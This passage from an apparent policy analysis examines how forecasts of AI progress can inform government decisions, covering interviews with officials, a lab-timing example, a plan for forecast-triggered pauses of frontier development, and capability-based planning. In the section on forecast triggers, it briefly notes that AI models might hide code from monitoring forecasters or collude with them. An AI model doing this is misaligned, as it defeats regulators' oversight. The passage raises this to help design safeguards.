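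To find out why, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the market or a related forecasting project. They asked how such projects could become permanent, and sorted the answers by the obstacle each one implied:

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Analysts had no career reason to use the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them | 60% |
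| Decision makers weren't interested in probabilities | 56% |
| People didn't know how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| The tools were hard to use | 8% |
| People distrusted methods they couldn't follow | 8% |

The difference between a 20% and a 40% chance matters for some decisions but not others, though one interviewee said it doesn't matter for most important foreign policy choices. A safeguard that costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million of damage is worth buying whenever the chance of the damage exceeds 10%, so both forecasts lead to the same decision. If the safeguard costs $30 million, the cutoff is 30%, and the decision maker needs to know which forecast is right.

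Officials also want to know the reasoning behind a forecast. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, who also worked on the survey of economists, says that government agencies use forecasts all the time. He helps produce a retail sales index that informs discussions at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, where colleagues can see the data and the model behind each number. He sees less evidence that crowd forecasts are useful to officials, who find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online.

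The table shows that 8% mentioned distrust of the method, but this probably understates the problem, because Samotin and colleagues counted at least one complaint about missing reasons under lack of interest. They also found many of their interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, so the interviewees may have been more sympathetic than a typical analyst.

Officials may have had good reason to be cautious. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, reviewed the studies and concluded that the best forecasters seem only slightly better than subject experts. It also quotes the forecaster Michael Story on Britain's response to Covid. Story says the prime minister's adviser, Dominic Cummings, said that some of the most useful material he circulated in government was qualitative explanation rather than forecasts.

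Many interviewees thought that a single senior official could change analysts' incentives by asking to see the forecasts. Sixty percent would require analysts to mention a relevant crowd forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Others feared that analysts would treat this as a formality. The rule would suit milestone-indexed forecasts, because an analyst who disagreed would have to say whether they disputed the milestone's date or the institution's predicted reaction.

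### A route into policy

Policy writer Anton Leicht's *Powerless Predictions* argues that forecasts of AI progress have had little effect even on policy groups that take them seriously. Many people make predictions and many lobby for laws, but almost nobody works out what the predictions imply for the lobbying. Leicht thinks advocates in 2023 could have foreseen that legal thresholds based on training compute would become less precise, a weakness that contributed to the veto of SB 1047, an earlier California AI bill.

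Leicht thinks AI laws can pass mainly during brief periods after a striking event, such as the first major misuse of AI or the first visible wave of job losses, so a group needs to have its allies, reputation and proposals ready beforehand. Events in September 2026 partly support this. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal could press for a vote quickly because they had introduced their bill a year earlier, but the Senate left for its recess without passing it.

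Leicht recommends that each organization bet on one course of events, even though the organization may become nearly irrelevant if events go another way. This makes more sense for a group of organizations than for one alone. Suppose four courses are equally likely. A specialist has a 40% chance of shaping policy if its own course comes about and no chance otherwise, while a generalist has a 10% chance in every case. Either kind of organization then has a 10% chance overall. But four specialists who cover all four courses have a 40% chance that one of them succeeds, compared with 34% for four generalists who succeed or fail independently. If two specialists choose the same course and leave another uncovered, the specialists' chance falls to 36%, or lower if those two tend to fail together. A government can't specialize because it has to deal with whatever happens.

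In early 2026 the Swift Centre, a British forecasting organization, tried to supply the missing step with a competition. It published five forecasts of events over the following 18 to 24 months, on subjects such as autonomous weapons, jobs in British finance and a crash in AI investment. Entrants had to write a few pages of advice to a named political leader, with up to three options, the costs and risks of each, and a recommendation. The format was meant for an official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation.

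The competition drew 29 entries, including one on British policy for autonomous weapons and another on India's exposure to a crash in the AI chip market. This shows that outsiders are willing to turn a probability into options for a minister, but not that ministers want those options. The organizers planned to send the best entries to relevant officials but have not reported that any official acted on one. All five forecasts covered fixed periods, so the competition didn't test whether advice tied to a milestone is harder to write or use.

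### A safeguard that takes 18 months

Suppose a government will need a secure laboratory for testing dangerous models as soon as AI reaches a certain milestone. The laboratory takes 18 months to build, and officials think the milestone is equally likely to come at any time between 6 and 36 months from now.

A forecast tied to a capability milestone can show what the laboratory will have to do and how much harm it might prevent. Both may be the same whether the milestone comes in 6 months or 36. But the officials also need a forecast of the milestone's date to decide whether to start building today.

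| When building starts | Chance the laboratory is late | Average time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 40% | 2.4 months |
| In 6 months | 60% | 5.4 months |
| In 12 months, or at the milestone if that is sooner | 80% | 9 months |
| At the milestone | 100% | 18 months |

In the averages, a laboratory that is ready on time counts as zero months late. Even if work starts immediately, there is a 40% chance that the laboratory will be late, because it takes 18 months to get ready and the milestone may come sooner. If work starts only when the milestone arrives, the laboratory will be 18 months late.

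Waiting can still save money, so the officials need to compare the two costs. Let p be the chance that the milestone comes before the laboratory is ready, H the harm from each month without it, and S the saving from starting a month later. They should start now if

p × H > S

If each month without the laboratory would cause $50 million of harm, a month's delay costs about 0.4 × $50 million = $20 million. The officials should wait only if the delay saves more than $20 million.

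An earlier milestone that serves as a warning, such as one of Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, can make the date less important. If the time between the warning and the main milestone is at least as long as the time needed to build the laboratory, officials can start building at the warning and finish on time. If it is shorter, starting at the warning would make the laboratory late by the difference, so officials should choose a starting date from the forecast of when the main milestone will come.

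If the warning always comes 20 months ahead and hasn't come yet, the officials have at least 20 months left and can safely wait. If it comes only 10 months ahead, waiting for it makes the laboratory eight months late every time. Starting immediately is much better in that case. Because no warning has come yet, the milestone must be 10 to 36 months away, so the laboratory would be late in about three cases out of ten, and the average delay across all cases would be 1.2 months.

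In practice the lead is uncertain. If it follows a bell curve with an average of 20 months and a standard deviation of four, it will be shorter than 18 months about 31% of the time. Officials who want to be 90% sure of finishing in time need a warning that comes 23 months ahead on average. The lead must also cover the time it takes to learn of the warning and approve the money. If that takes six months, an 18-month project needs a lead of at least 24 months.

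A small early investment can let officials wait for a warning instead of starting a project on a set date. If paying for the design and permits now cuts the remaining work to nine months, a ten-month warning is enough. The reaction lag can also add to the lead time. If the government needs the laboratory only once Congress passes a testing law, officials can also use the months between the milestone and the law. Relying on this lag is risky, since the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models only three days after their release.

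Choosing a starting date also exposes the project to errors in the forecast. An official who used the biosecurity study's dates for virology to plan an 18-month project that would be ready by the start of 2030 would have started in mid-2028, more than three years after a model reached the milestone.

### Letting forecasts trigger regulation

Most companies' if-then commitments depend on what a model can already do. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, would have regulators act earlier, when forecasts of a disaster rise too high. The plan works in four steps:

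1. A public agency or its contractor runs several AI forecasters that can read the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company.
2. Each one estimates the chance of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the companies' planned work continues.
3. If the risk passes a set limit, the regulator pauses frontier development, and people carry out a thorough audit.
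4. Work resumes once the forecast risk of resuming has stayed low enough for a fixed period.

One of Abaluck's sample questions shows how specific these forecasts would have to be. Forecasters would assume that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 1, 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. They would then estimate the chance that, by June 1, 2029, a biological incident kills at least a million people and access to the model is a substantial cause.

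The main weakness is that companies and their models would have a strong reason to manipulate the trigger. A company could keep alarming results out of the notes the forecasters read. Abaluck proposes audits and heavy penalties for this, including criminal liability and the loss of permission to train models. A model might also hide code from the forecasters or collude with them. Using forecasters from several developers without telling the companies which ones would make collusion harder, but Abaluck doubts that regulators can entirely prevent models from hiding code.

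The limit is hard to set. Abaluck considers a 10% risk of extinction within a year clearly unacceptable, but leaves lower limits to later work. The decision also depends on how the regulator combines risks. One option Abaluck mentions is to use the largest single risk. If five independent disasters each had a 3% chance, a regulator using this method with a 10% limit would do nothing, although the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%.

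Nobody could check the forecasts that mattered most. They assume that work continues, so if a forecast of 12% risk led to a pause, a forecasting platform would annul the question. A forecaster that exaggerated every risk could therefore stop development repeatedly without getting a bad score. Abaluck would test the forecasters on more frequent events, such as release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, but a forecaster that predicted those well could still be poor at predicting disasters.

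In Abaluck's analysis from June 2026, the best AI models were about as accurate as the median member of the public and less accurate than superforecasters, so the plan uses human superforecasters alongside the models until the models match them. The models nearly caught up with professional forecasters on ordinary Metaculus questions that summer, but the regulator would need them to forecast conditional questions well.

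Some experts object to any automatic trigger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that AI had already passed professional exams and other milestones without a dramatic change in policy. It recommends agreeing in advance on when to reassess a policy, but not on what to do then. For example, a reassessment could be due when AI automates more than half of AI research. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, takes a similar view in Harvard Kennedy School's account of a 2026 conference. She wants predictions to take her "up to the point of decision", with a person responsible for what follows.

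The argument from past inaction has weakened. The review came out in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and an executive order followed within 56 days. But that order was much milder than the mandatory approval officials had discussed in May, and an automatic trigger would prevent that kind of retreat. Abaluck's plan is a compromise between the two views because the pause is automatic but people then carry out the audit.

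Forecasts that look at most 12 months ahead would come too late for a laboratory that takes 18 months to build. If a forecast triggered construction 12 months before the milestone, the regulator could make up the difference by pausing AI development for at least six months while builders finished.

### Preparing for many scenarios at once

Mengesha and colleagues would avoid relying on forecasts. Their method, capability-based planning, comes from defense and disaster planning. Here "capability" means something a government can do, such as shutting down a deployed model, so "ability" is a clearer word.

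The planners first choose four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind, they pick three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and look for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations, regardless of how likely it is. For every scenario, they ask whether an ability would be useful, whether a competent government could improvise it in time and whether anything could replace it. They also rate how well the ability would work and how much harm it would do to others.

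A government can then rank the abilities by whatever rule it prefers. One rule favors abilities that help in many scenarios without serious side effects. Another counts only abilities that would decisively change the outcome. In a pilot, getting institutions to act and working with other countries ranked near the top under every rule except the one about decisive effects. Under that rule, getting institutions to act met the standard in only 4% of scenarios, and containing a deployed model ranked first with 32%.

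In the pilot, the researchers also judged that governments would generally need to prepare 12 of the 13 abilities before a crisis. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, so a government that lacked one of those 12 might fail even if it had the rest. These results are tentative because the researchers did the rating themselves, covered only 13 of 65 abilities and rated each at most twice.

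The method's main weakness is that it identifies which abilities a government should have but, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge, not when to invest in them. A government with money for three of the 12 abilities this year would still have to compare how long each one takes to build with forecasts or warnings, as in the laboratory example.

If planners leave out probabilities, every scenario counts equally, which is itself a judgment about likelihood. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that the United States once used for disaster planning involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of abilities toward responding to terrorism. In the AI pilot, seven of the 28 scenarios threaten human existence. An ability that helped only in those seven could score at most 25% under a rule that counts the scenarios where an ability helps, regardless of their severity. An agency that wanted more money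 could also game this method by proposing scenarios that need its own services.

### Matching the forecast to the decision

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends basing different policies on different kinds of evidence. Security rules should respond to what a model can demonstrably do, even before its release. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts, because laboratories and skilled staff take years to develop. Help for workers can respond to measured changes in jobs and wages.

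A government can wait for unemployment to rise before it pays workers extra benefits, but legislators and agencies may need years to set up the payment system. The government therefore has to schedule that work by calendar date, even if the payments depend on a milestone. The table shows which parts of five common decisions to schedule by date and which to tie to a milestone.

| Decision | Most useful form of forecast | Reason |
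|---|---|---|
| Budget | Calendar-indexed, for the years the money will cover | Legislators approve money on fixed dates, so officials need the chance that new costs will arise before the next budget. |
| Statute | Calendar-indexed for passing the law, milestone-indexed for the duties in it | Congress acts on its own timetable, but a duty that begins at a stated capability still applies if AI gets there years early or late. |
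| Emergency plan | Milestone-indexed, for many different milestones and warning shots | Staff need to know what will probably happen in the days after an event, whenever it comes. |
| Security investment | A forecast of the milestone's date, and of how far ahead any warning will come | Builders can wait for a warning only if its lead is longer than the build time. |
| Public communication | Calendar-indexed, as a range of dates, with the milestone explained in plain words | Few people know how close AI is to a given capability, and a single date that slips can look like a broken promise. |
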